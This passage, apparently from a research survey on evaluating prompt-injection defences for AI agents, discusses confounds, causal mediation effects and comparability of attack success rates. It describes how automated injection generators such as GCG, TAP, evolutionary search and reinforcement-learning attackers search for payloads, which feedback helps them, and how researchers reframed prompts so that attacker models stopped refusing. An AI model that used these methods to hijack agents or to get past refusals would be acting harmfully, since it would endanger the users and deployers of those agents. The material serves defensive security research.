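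If the experimenter allows 600 attempts against the undefended agent and 100 against the defended one, the payloads will differ for a reason unrelated to the defence. Such a confound also arises if a more skilled person attacks one of the two agents. Luck is another confound when there is only one search per condition, because one search may happen to find a strong payload and the other may not. Luck tends to even out over many searches, but an unequal budget biases all of them in the same direction.

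The same variable can be a mediator in one setting and a confound in another. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender first chooses how much to invest and the attacker then chooses how much effort to make. Faster repair shortens each compromise and makes attacking less worthwhile, so the attacker invests less and succeeds less often. At the lowest attack cost in the model, letting the defender invest in response cut the expected time spent compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. The attacker's reduced effort is a mediator here because the defence caused it. This reduction helps the defender, whereas rewriting payloads usually hurts the defender.

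These results come from a mathematical model with chosen parameters, so they don't show how far real attackers would cut back. But they do show that an experiment with equal budgets misses any benefit from persuading attackers to give up sooner. If it allows 600 attempts in every condition, it measures the total effect for an attacker who always makes up to 600 attempts.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* rightly uses identical payloads, because it tests whether the same text works better in a tool's output or in its description. Someone asking which location an attacker could exploit more successfully would want attacks specialised for each location, because the specialisation is a result of the location. Any difference in the effort put into developing the two kinds of attack would confound that comparison.

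Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tried to remove this kind of confound while still letting the attack adapt. They warn against comparing conditions "under unequal attack optimization pressure", which could happen if researchers borrowed old attacks or wrote their own. They therefore ran the same automated search, with the same budget, separately in each condition. Some searches found a very strong attack and others found nothing, so they averaged over 18 searches per condition.

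Researchers can also match the search when they compare attacks. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tests whether agents can piece together a malicious instruction from fragments. Its closest comparison is an attack that states the instruction openly and has the same targets, user tasks, attacker goals, search budget, scoring and feedback, so none of these can explain a difference between the two attacks. But the open version also omits the filler text, so the comparison measures the combined effect of fragments and filler.

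### What each experiment estimates

Researchers in epidemiology and statistics had already named these effects. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Sander Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" in 1992, and Pearl later adopted it under the name "natural direct effect". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains the terms using a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works.

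The total effect compares patients with and without the drug while they take aspirin as they please. The controlled direct effect compares them when everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect compares them when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

In a security experiment, the defence takes the place of the drug and the payload takes the place of the aspirin. The invented example gives four different answers, depending on which payloads the experimenter uses:

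| Payloads used | Effect estimated | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The handwritten template on both agents | Controlled direct effect for that template | 17% to 5% (−12 points) |
| Those found against the undefended agent, on both agents | Natural direct effect of adding the defence | 60% to 20% (−40 points) |
| Those found against the defended agent, on both agents | Direct effect with the attacker already adapted | 55% to 50% (−5 points) |
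| Those found against each agent, on that agent | Total effect | 60% to 50% (−10 points) |

The first three are all fixed-payload effects. A benchmark that uses one prewritten template estimates a controlled direct effect, as in AgentDojo's tests of defences and Dhouib and colleagues' static results. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* also estimates a controlled direct effect, with the payload's location as the condition. To estimate the natural direct effect, the experimenter first has to find the payloads that a generator would use against the undefended agent.

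The −12 and the −40 differ because a defence can do more against strong payloads than against a template that rarely worked in the first place. VanderWeele later proposed a four-part version of his decomposition, set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, which makes this gap a separate term. In the example, that term is −40 − (−12) = −28, and the full sum is

−12 − 28 − 5 + 35 = −10

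These terms matter when someone subtracts a static result from an adaptive one to find out how much adaptation helped the attacker. Here the new payloads succeed on the defended agent 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the old ones, but the subtraction gives −10 − (−12) = +2, as if adapting had gained the attacker almost nothing. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when exposure and mediator interact, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives a number with no meaningful causal interpretation.

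Natural direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl defines the natural indirect effect as the change when the condition stays at its starting value and only the mediator shifts. In the example, that means running the new payloads on the undefended agent, which gives −5. Adding this to the natural direct effect of −40 gives −45 rather than the total effect of −10. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, which here is −40 − (−30). *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids this mistake by labelling each effect "pure" or "total", depending on whether the other variable stays at its original or its new value. The total effect is then the sum of a pure direct effect and a total indirect effect, or of a total direct effect and a pure indirect effect.

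In medicine, natural direct effects are hard to measure because researchers can't know how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without treatment unless they observe the same patient both ways. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* even says that no experiment can test natural effects. A software agent is easier to observe both ways. An experimenter can find a payload against the undefended agent, restore the user's task and all the stored data, add the defence and run the same payload again. Random variation remains, so the experimenter still needs repeated runs and several searches. A human attacker is also harder to reset than the agent, because they will remember what worked on one version when they attack the other.

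Experiments that run a separate search in each condition estimate the total effect for the generator and budget used. Gros and Gleave did this to test whether it is safer to present untrusted text to a language model as the result of a simulated tool call. The model graded answers to maths problems, and the attacker tried to get a passing verdict without solving the problem. For each prompt layout, three attacker models ran six searches each, with seven rounds of revision, and Gros and Gleave tested the best payload from each search on 60 new problems. They call these attacks "static" because one payload serves for every problem, although the search tailors it to the layout. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the ASR was 57% with the text in the user's message and 91% with it in the tool result.

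The experiment supports the conclusion that this layout is worse against attackers of this kind. It gives weaker support for the explanation Gros and Gleave suggest, that models trust a claim of prior verification more when it arrives in a tool result. That explanation concerns the layout's direct effect, but the searches ran separately, so the tool layout may also have led the generators to different and better payloads. Running the same payloads in both layouts would test the explanation.

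Some comparisons fall between the static and adaptive designs. He et al. plot the highest static ASR and the highest adaptive ASR they observed for each defence. The most successful static template may differ between defences, so comparing two static bars may include a small amount of adaptation, as with AgentDojo's best-of-four attack.

### What a deployer needs to know

The best argument against relying on fixed payloads is that someone deploying an agent can't make attackers keep using last month's text. If attackers respond to a defence, the deployer will face the total effect, however hard it is to explain. In the example, a deployer who knew only the natural direct effect would expect one attack in five to succeed, but would eventually see one in two succeed.

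Letting the attack adapt can change which defence a deployer should choose. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for web-browsing agents against attacks that appear on the page. On one agent, prewritten attacks succeeded against a defence called SnapGuard in 15.9% of cases and against one called DeAction in 70.4%. Adaptive attacks raised those figures to 80.6% and 74.1%, which put DeAction slightly ahead.

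An adaptive attack can also reverse which model looks safer. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of 1,024 tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and on 0.49% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 30.66% and 65.23%. The extra attempts account for an unknown part of both increases, but the limit was the same for both models. The second pair of numbers is far more relevant to a buyer worried about persistent attackers.

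*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied how much real attackers adapt, using data from the online game Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into one another's accounts. They could read every attack made on their own account. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar texts that were circulating but had never reached that player. Of the successful attacks that tricked the model into granting access directly, 23.2% were texts the attacker had previously received. Copying an attack that works is therefore a normal part of human attacking, so fixed payloads are more realistic than they might seem.

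Players also changed their defences after a break-in. The success rate of attacks from the same family, meaning texts that share much of their wording, then fell by 24.5 percentage points against those players, relative to other defenders. This figure is closer to a fixed-payload effect than to a total effect, because it excludes any unrelated attacks that players tried instead. It comes from observing a game in 2023 and 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the guard, so it is weak evidence about criminals attacking current agents.

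Pearl describes a firm that wants to know whether to conceal a decision from a competitor, and a deployer is in a similar position. The natural direct effect is what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react. For a deployer, this is the effect of a defence that attackers haven't noticed, or can't study because they never see what the agent does with their text. In the example, the ASR would be 20%. Pearl's firm might also bluff by making the competitor believe that the firm has taken a decision when it hasn't. A deployer who announced the defence without installing it might push attackers towards the new payloads, which succeed on the undefended agent 55% of the time instead of 60%.

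Fixed payloads are the right choice for finding out why a system is vulnerable, for example whether a change in training makes a model less likely to obey the same text. They also suit threats that can't adapt, such as instructions posted on a public website months ago for any agent to read. Pearl gives another reason for studying direct effects, using a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it would otherwise be to become pregnant, but its direct biological effect carries over from one population to another. This argument is less persuasive for prompt injection, because when defence and payload interact, the direct effect changes from one set of payloads to another, as with the −40 and the −5.

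Total effects don't automatically carry over either, because they depend on the attacker. A generator that reads full transcripts and makes hundreds of attempts is a poor stand-in for someone who sends one email and never gets a reply. The total effect is the right guide for a deployer whose attackers can probe the agent and learn from the results, if the generator in the experiment has similar skill, feedback and resources. By also measuring the natural direct effect, that deployer can see how much it would help to keep attackers from learning, through secrecy or limits on queries. In the example, it would help by up to 30 points, the difference between facing the new payloads and facing the old ones.

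## How do automated attack generators work, and how much do their results vary?

The total effect of a defence depends on the attacker, which is a program in most of the adaptive experiments described so far. A program is easier to reset between conditions than a person, but its results depend on chance, the feedback it gets and the language model it uses. Any of these can change the ASR as much as a defence does.

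### The search loop

Most automated generators repeatedly propose candidate payloads, score each one, select the most promising, and use the results to write the next batch. The loop ends when a payload succeeds, the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

The scoring step is the hardest to get right. The experimenter cares only whether the attack succeeded, but most early candidates fail, and if every failure scores zero, the program has no basis for choosing which ones to build on. Generators therefore usually use a substitute score that is higher for failures that came closer to succeeding.

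GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) works on individual tokens and needs a copy of the target's weights. The attacker chooses a reply y that a hijacked model would give, and GCG looks for a payload x that makes the reply as probable as possible. In other words, it minimises the loss

L(x) = −log P(y | x and the rest of the context)

The gradient of this loss estimates, for each position in the payload, which replacement tokens would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because a token can't change by a small amount. GCG therefore computes the actual loss for a batch of swaps, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats.

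*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adapted GCG to AgentDojo, with 15 adjustable tokens on each side of a plain statement of the attacker's goal. For the target y, the researchers used a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the goal, rather than the harmful tool call itself, because tool calls are long and a single wrong character breaks them. The sentence also worked better in a trial. A payload can therefore reach a low loss and still fail the benchmark's check, because the agent may agree to carry out the goal and then not do it.

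TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) doesn't need the target model's weights. An attacker model writes payloads, the target runs with each one, and a third model, the judge, scores the target's first response from 1 to 10. In the AgentDojo version, the tree starts from three payloads. The attacker model writes three revisions of each surviving payload, and the program keeps at most eight for the next round. The attacker model receives its earlier attempts on the same branch, with their scores, the agent's replies and any tool calls.

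An evolutionary (or genetic) search keeps a varied population instead of a tree. The one in *Divide and Inject* sorts candidates into a grid by their length and by how far their wording has moved from the starting text. This lets it keep an unusual candidate that scores about as well as a conventional one. In each round it picks four parents, two from the best candidates and two from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then writes six new candidates based on the parents' scores and a GPT-4o judge's written explanation of what happened. With nine candidates at the start and at most 20 rounds, a search runs the target up to 9 + 20 × 6 = 129 times.

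Reinforcement learning improves the attacker model itself. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, both starting from the same nine-billion-parameter model. The attacker's reward was 1 if a program found that the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, and 0.05 if the attack failed but the output was in the right format. Training makes outputs more likely if they received a higher reward than expected, so an attacker that never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. For this reason, the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker on 3,995 successful attacks by other models. The attacker can also inject several times during one run of the agent, revising its text after seeing how the agent responded to the previous injection.

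| Method | Feedback needed | Size of a search in these experiments | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Probabilities and gradients from the target's weights | 800 steps of 256 candidates each | Starting tokens and choice of swaps |
| TAP | The target's replies and tool calls | Five levels, with up to 24 new candidates in a round | Sampling by the attacker model, target and judge |
| Evolutionary search | Tool calls and the final state of the environment | Up to 129 runs of the target | Choice of parents, and sampling by all three models |
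| Reinforcement learning | Success or failure over many training runs | 56 GPUs to train attacker and defender together | Sampling during training and again during the attack |

Newer generators for agents mostly keep this loop but make better use of the agent's behaviour. *Divide and Inject* compares its search with AgentVigil, a black-box search for injections, and IterInject, which revises payloads using feedback from failed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis's AUTOPI also revises failed attacks, using their transcripts. A transcript can show, for example, that the agent called the right tool with the wrong recipient, so the generator can correct that detail.

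### GCG and TAP on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo comparison used five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of the four environments, which gives 80 pairs. Each method either searched for a payload tailored to one pair or for a universal one, meaning a reusable wrapper that fits around any attacker goal. The researchers optimised the universal wrappers on a separate set of 18 training pairs. They ran every search four times with different random seeds and tested each resulting payload six times. These are the results on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-5 writing TAP's payloads:

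| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, tailored payloads | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| ASR, universal payloads | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| Time per tailored search | 1.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Time per universal search | 21.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

TAP did about twice as well in much less time, without access to the weights. It also requires paid calls to GPT-5 and to the GPT-5-mini judge, a cost that the times don't reflect.

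GCG's gradient doesn't seem to be much use here. When the researchers replaced gradient-guided swaps with random ones in two of the environments, the attack success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. Random text placed around the goal, with no search, did worse than GCG. It therefore looks as if most of GCG's success comes from testing many candidates and keeping the best. The random-swap version still needs the target's probabilities to calculate the loss, so an attacker without access to them couldn't use it as it stands. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, also found gradient methods the least effective.

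This comparison is narrow because Qwen3-4B is the only model that both methods attacked directly. GCG can't search directly against GPT-5, whose weights are private, and a technical problem kept TAP from running against Gemma, the other open-weight model. The choice of model to write TAP's payloads can also reverse the result for universal attacks. TAP's universal payloads did better than GCG's when GPT-5 wrote them, but with GPT-5-mini as the attacker they had an ASR of 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, less than half of GCG's 24.1%. TAP's tailored payloads still beat GCG's with GPT-5-mini, at 36.6%.

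### Luck in the search

*Divide and Inject* repeated its main comparison, between fragmented and openly stated instructions, with three random seeds on four models. The figures are the mean ASR and the standard deviation across seeds:

| Target | Open instruction | Fragments in filler |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 8.2% ± 1.9 | 68.3% ± 3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.3% ± 3.3 | 90.5% ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.8% ± 3.8 | 65.8% ± 0.7 |
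| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.0% ± 5.8 | 73.7% ± 2.6 |

The gaps between the two attacks range from 23 to 60 points, far more than luck could plausibly explain. A smaller effect would be harder to see. If two conditions each have one run with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(5.8² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.2 points

A defence that seemed to lower the ASR by 10 points in such an experiment might have had no effect. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

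These spreads are also small because each run averages the results of 81 separate searches, one for every pair of user task and attacker goal. If each search had an independent 30% chance of success, the average over 81 would have a standard deviation of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 81) ≈ 5.1 points

which is close to the 5.8 observed for Muse-Glimmer-30B. For a single search with a 30% chance, the standard deviation is 46 points. An experiment that runs one search per condition and uses the resulting payload on every task has no such averaging. Gros and Gleave's searches, some of which found a very strong attack while others found nothing, show how much this can matter.

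Universal attacks have the same weakness. In the AgentDojo comparison, the 44.6% for TAP's tailored payloads on Qwen3-4B comes from 320 searches (80 pairs with four seeds each), while the 45.2% for universal payloads comes from four searches. Testing each universal payload on 80 pairs measures that payload precisely but gives little indication of what a fifth search would have found.

The target also adds randomness, so a payload can work on one try and fail on the next. Against GPT-5, TAP's tailored and universal payloads had similar ASRs of 4.5% and 4.7%. But the universal payloads succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones, which worked on fewer pairs but more reliably. The researchers describe the 30% and 14% as success rates within four attempts. Four single tries with an average success rate of 4.7% would be expected to succeed on at most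 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of pairs, however the successes were distributed. The 30% therefore almost certainly includes the six repeated tests of each payload, for up to 24 tries per pair. *Divide and Inject* ends the search after one successful run and counts it as a success, so a payload doesn't have to work twice.

Training an attacker or a defence adds another source of random variation. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 41.3% ± 0.9 against their undefended model, but all three runs use the same trained attacker, so the ±0.9 doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the attacker again. They also compared four ways of choosing the attacker's opponents during training, which produced attackers with ASRs from 57.4% to 65.7% against the same undefended model, counting only runs in which the agent reached a payload. They trained each version only once, so we can't tell whether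 a higher ASR comes from a better method or a lucky training run, and they call these differences descriptive.

Dhouib and colleagues trained their defence with three different seeds and tested it against static attacks. For the Gemma model, the attack success rate was 1.0% ± 0.3 on AgentDojo but 1.6% ± 1.8 on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Because the attacks were static, the variation on AgentDyn can't come from an attacker's search. It suggests that the same training recipe can produce noticeably different levels of protection.

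### What the attacker gets to see

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of feedback by freezing both the trained attacker and the undefended agent, then hiding information from the attacker. It could inject up to three times in each of 1,187 cases:

| Information available to the attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions and the attacker's own earlier attempts | 38.75% |
| The same, without the agent's updated behaviour | 36.82% |
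| A history from a different task | 35.97% |
| Neither the agent's actions nor earlier attempts | 29.57% |

Removing all the feedback lowered the attacker's success rate by 9.2 percentage points, from 460 successes to 351. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because repeating the full-feedback run with identical settings gave 39.26%, a difference of only six cases. The drops of two and three points in the middle rows are much weaker evidence, since they are about 1 and 1.5 standard errors if we ignore the pairing of cases.

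Extra injections helped mainly because the attacker could learn between them. A single injection with feedback had an attack success rate of 28.56%, almost as high as the rate for three injections without feedback. With feedback, going from one injection to three raised the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

The 9.2-point difference may overstate how much feedback helps attackers in general. This attacker learned to attack with feedback and was then tested without it. An attacker trained without feedback might have learned to write payloads that need no revision. The experiment measures how much worse one attacker does when it loses feedback, which could happen in practice if a deployer stopped showing outsiders what the agent did.

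The attacker's training mattered more than its feedback. Against the same frozen, undefended agent, the ASR was 38.8% for the model before any attack training, 49.6% after it learned from successful examples, and 65.7% after reinforcement learning. Testing with only the untrained attacker would have missed much of the agent's vulnerability. These rates again cover only runs where the agent reached a payload, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

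### The attacker model and its instructions

The AgentDojo researchers ran all their TAP experiments with two attacker models and left everything else unchanged:

| Attacker model | Qwen3-4B, tailored | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, tailored | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker model did better everywhere, but its advantage was much larger for universal payloads, which have to work across many tasks. The researchers suggest that these payloads are harder to write, and that the weaker model settled on tricks that suited individual tasks. That is plausible, but the universal comparison is based on four searches per attacker model.

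The table also gives a little evidence about the effect of the capability gap between attacker and target, because GPT-5-mini was weaker than one target and stronger than the other. With tailored payloads, GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5 2.8% of the time, so an attacker doesn't have to be as capable as its target to succeed. Two attackers and two targets are too few to show how the ASR changes as the gap widens. The two attackers also differed in more than capability, since GPT-5 refused less often.

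Refusals are a serious problem for generators built on commercial models, whose developers train them not to write attacks. In the TAP experiments, the attacker model sometimes returned nothing usable, sometimes returned a polite refusal in place of the payload, and sometimes produced a properly formatted payload containing a warning to the target that it was an attack. A test that records these outcomes as failed attacks is partly measuring the attacker model's willingness to write attacks.

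The researchers reduced the problem by changing the instructions. They told the attacker model that the work was a defensive security assessment in an isolated environment, and they told the judge to give the lowest scores when the target refused. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, empty payloads fell from 37% of outcomes to 2% while written refusals rose from 10% to 21%, so the combined share fell from about 47% to 23%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which helped more. Two teams using the same attacker model and the same search could get quite different attack success rates because one wrote a better prompt.

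Instructions also limit what the generator may write. In *Divide and Inject*, no single fragment may contain the whole malicious instruction. Under that rule but without the filler text, the search found no successful payload on any of four models. With about 8,000 tokens of filler, the same rule and search budget gave an average ASR of 75.3%. For openly stated instructions, adding filler lowered the average from 29.3% to 25.3%. A small change to the search space made far more difference than the choice of seed.

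### Different generators find different weaknesses

It would be convenient if some generators were simply stronger than others, so that an experimenter could pick the best one and use it on every target. The wider comparison in *Divide and Inject* suggests otherwise. These are the ASRs for five of its seven targets, with the average over all seven:

| Target | TAP | IterInject | AgentVigil | Evolutionary, open instruction | Evolutionary, fragments in filler |
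|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84.0% | 56.8% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.6% | 22.2% | 38.3% | 37.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 1.2% | 17.3% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Average of all seven | 26.3% | 32.6% | 30.0% | 32.8% | 61.4% |

The four attacks that state the instruction openly look about equally good on average, but TAP was the best attack of all on Ministral-3-14B and the worst on Qwen-3.6-27B. Which target looks safer also depends on the generator. Gemma-4-31B looks far more secure than GPT-4.1 under TAP (8.6% against 66.7%), but the order reverses under the fragmented attack (91.4% against 58.0%).

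Some of this variation may reflect unequal effort, since the researchers matched the two evolutionary attacks but included the other methods only as reference points. Even between the matched attacks, which one does better can depend on when the search stops. On GPT-4.1, the open instruction was ahead early in the search, and the fragmented attack caught up later. Matching the number of candidates also doesn't equalize computation, because every candidate with filler makes the target read thousands of extra tokens.

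### When a search finds nothing

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to failing for reasons unrelated to the target, so Dhouib and colleagues didn't count PISmith's failed runs as evidence of robustness.

Zhang and colleagues froze their finished defence and went on training the attacker against it. The ASR started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% with seven successful attacks, and then fell back to between 0.19% and 0.35%. They present this as a test of robustness to newly learned attacks. It is more informative than the PISmith runs, because this family of attackers had already succeeded in roughly two thirds of runs against the undefended agent. But an attacker that succeeds about once in 280 tries gets very little useful feedback, so we would expect its search to stall whether or not better payloads existed.

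Their other tests suggest that better attacks existed. One trained attacker with a single attempt succeeded in 3 of the 1,187 cases. Four attackers from different stages of training, with two attempts each, succeeded in 59, or 5.0%. On another benchmark, AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, could rewrite each one once, and succeeded in 134 of 949 cases, or 14.1%. The attacker's goals on AgentLAB were of types that the defence hadn't seen in training, so the change of attacker doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a deployer who took the 0.59% as an upper limit would have greatly underestimated what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

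### Chance and systematic differences between conditions

When the same generator, with identical settings, attacks an agent with and without a defence, random variation in the searches and the target's replies averages out as the number of searches grows. Random variation from training an attacker is harder to remove, because a single trained attacker used in both conditions may happen to work better in one of them, and repeating the test with that attacker won't reveal this.

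The experimenter chooses the attacker model, its instructions and its feedback, so they don't vary by chance. Keeping them the same in both conditions prevents a confound, but the measured difference still depends on them. With universal payloads, the gap between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 is 10 points when GPT-5-mini writes the attacks and 40 points when GPT-5 does. Running more searches with GPT-5-mini would make the estimate of the 10-point gap more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 40.

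Identical settings can also work better in one condition than in the other. TAP stops early once the judge's scores pass a threshold, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared the judge with AgentDojo's own checks. The judge never marked a successful attack as a failure, but it often marked failures as successes. Its accuracy was 53.1% on Qwen3-4B and 85.9% on GPT-5, so about 47% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B were failures that the judge marked as successes, compared with 14% of those on GPT-5. Some of the searches against Qwen3-4B therefore probably stopped too soon, when another round might have found a payload that worked. A better judge would probably raise the ASR on both models, with more room for improvement on Qwen3-4B. Running more searches with the same judge would not remove this error.

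The payloads also differed by target. Against Qwen3-4B, a generic claim of authority often worked within the first two candidates. Such claims mostly failed against GPT-5, where the successful payloads looked like part of the document the agent was reading or a step the user's task required. The strategy changed because GPT-5 resisted the simpler payloads, so that change belongs in the total effect. The judge's errors, however, are measurement errors, and a real attacker who can see whether the money arrived wouldn't make them.

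## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Papers often compare an attack success rate with one from another paper and conclude that one system is safer, or one attack stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusion. Its examples are jailbreaks, but the argument also applies to prompt injection.

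### What an ASR estimates

Comparing attack success rates is like comparing survival rates in medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard drug are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because two-year and three-year survival are different quantities.

An ASR is also an estimate of an underlying quantity, the probability that an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability by a distribution of attacker goals, a criterion for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how much they can spend. The definition also needs a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements:

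- Conceptual coherence: comparing the two underlying probabilities has to make sense for the claim in question.
- Measurement validity: each ASR has to be a sound estimate of its own probability.

A narrow confidence interval guarantees neither, since it only covers sampling variation.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report ASRs that fail the first requirement, and they warn readers about this. They attacked twelve published defences, mostly using the same tests as each defence's developers. Their jailbreaks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and their injections on AgentDojo succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard. Because the two rates come from different tests, we can't conclude from them that PIGuard is the better defence.

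Two tests can meet these requirements with different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs one definition of toxicity but different test sentences. Similarly, two adaptive searches with the same budget can estimate comparable probabilities even though they produce different payloads. The comparison then shows which system is more vulnerable to that attacker, although the attribution problem remains.

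### 392 chances against one

The paper's main case concerns two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023. One is GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its reply. Huang and colleagues, who proposed Generation Exploitation, reported ASRs of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG.

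For each request, Generation Exploitation tried 49 settings and drew eight replies under each, for a total of 392 replies. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if a judge accepted it. GCG searched for 500 steps and then drew one reply to its final text. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore roughly the probability that at least one reply in 392 succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 is the probability that a single reply does.

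If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time (p = 0.01) has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98 of succeeding at least once in k = 392 independent tries, which is higher than both published figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using intermediate texts from its search. That would equalise the number of replies but not the computation, because GCG also evaluates hundreds of candidates at every step.

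They then tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from the settings and how much from repeated tries. They drew 49 replies to each request under every setting. The ASR for a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR for the best of 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while many others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average hardly moved, but a request with a small chance of success on each try will often succeed at least once in 49 tries.

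Repeating a request unchanged can be a strong attack. In one study, sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, produced at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each, the best had an ASR of 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Llama 2 is also an old model, so the 83% figure doesn't show how current models respond to repeated requests. But an attack that gets 50 tries still needs to be compared with a baseline in which the unmodified request also gets 50 tries.

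### More attempts can reverse the order

Unequal numbers of attempts aren't the only problem. Two systems can swap places when both face the same number, because the ASR depends on how vulnerability is spread over the goals. If goal i has success probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then

ASR@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose the attack always succeeds against system A on 10% of the goals and never on the rest. Against system B, it has a 5% chance of success on each goal.

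| Attempts per goal | ASR on A | ASR on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 10% | 92.3% |

B looks safer if the attacker gets one or two attempts, and A looks safer from three onwards. Both rankings are correct. A deployer whose agent reads one hostile email would prefer B, while one whose attackers can keep trying would much prefer A.

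Real systems fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that injections in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rate at 100 attempts is much lower, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the success rate within 100 attempts from the rate on one attempt, and has to measure it.

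The formula also assumes that attempts don't influence one another. In an adaptive search they do, so the way the attempts are arranged matters as well as their number. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. One, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request.

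| Arrangement | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The revision gave rewriting fewer starting points as well as fewer replies, so Nguyen and colleagues don't attribute the change to the number of replies alone. They ran each arrangement only once, on 50 requests, and don't claim statistical significance. A fall from 64% to 16% is too large to attribute to the choice of requests, but we don't know how much the size of the fall would vary if they repeated the searches.

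Papers also need to define what counts as an attempt. An attacker might try 600 payloads on a private copy of an agent and then send the real agent one email. Counting the payloads tried on the copy gives 600 attempts, while counting the messages sent to the real agent gives one. A deployer can limit outsiders to a few messages but may have no control over how many payloads they try on a copy.

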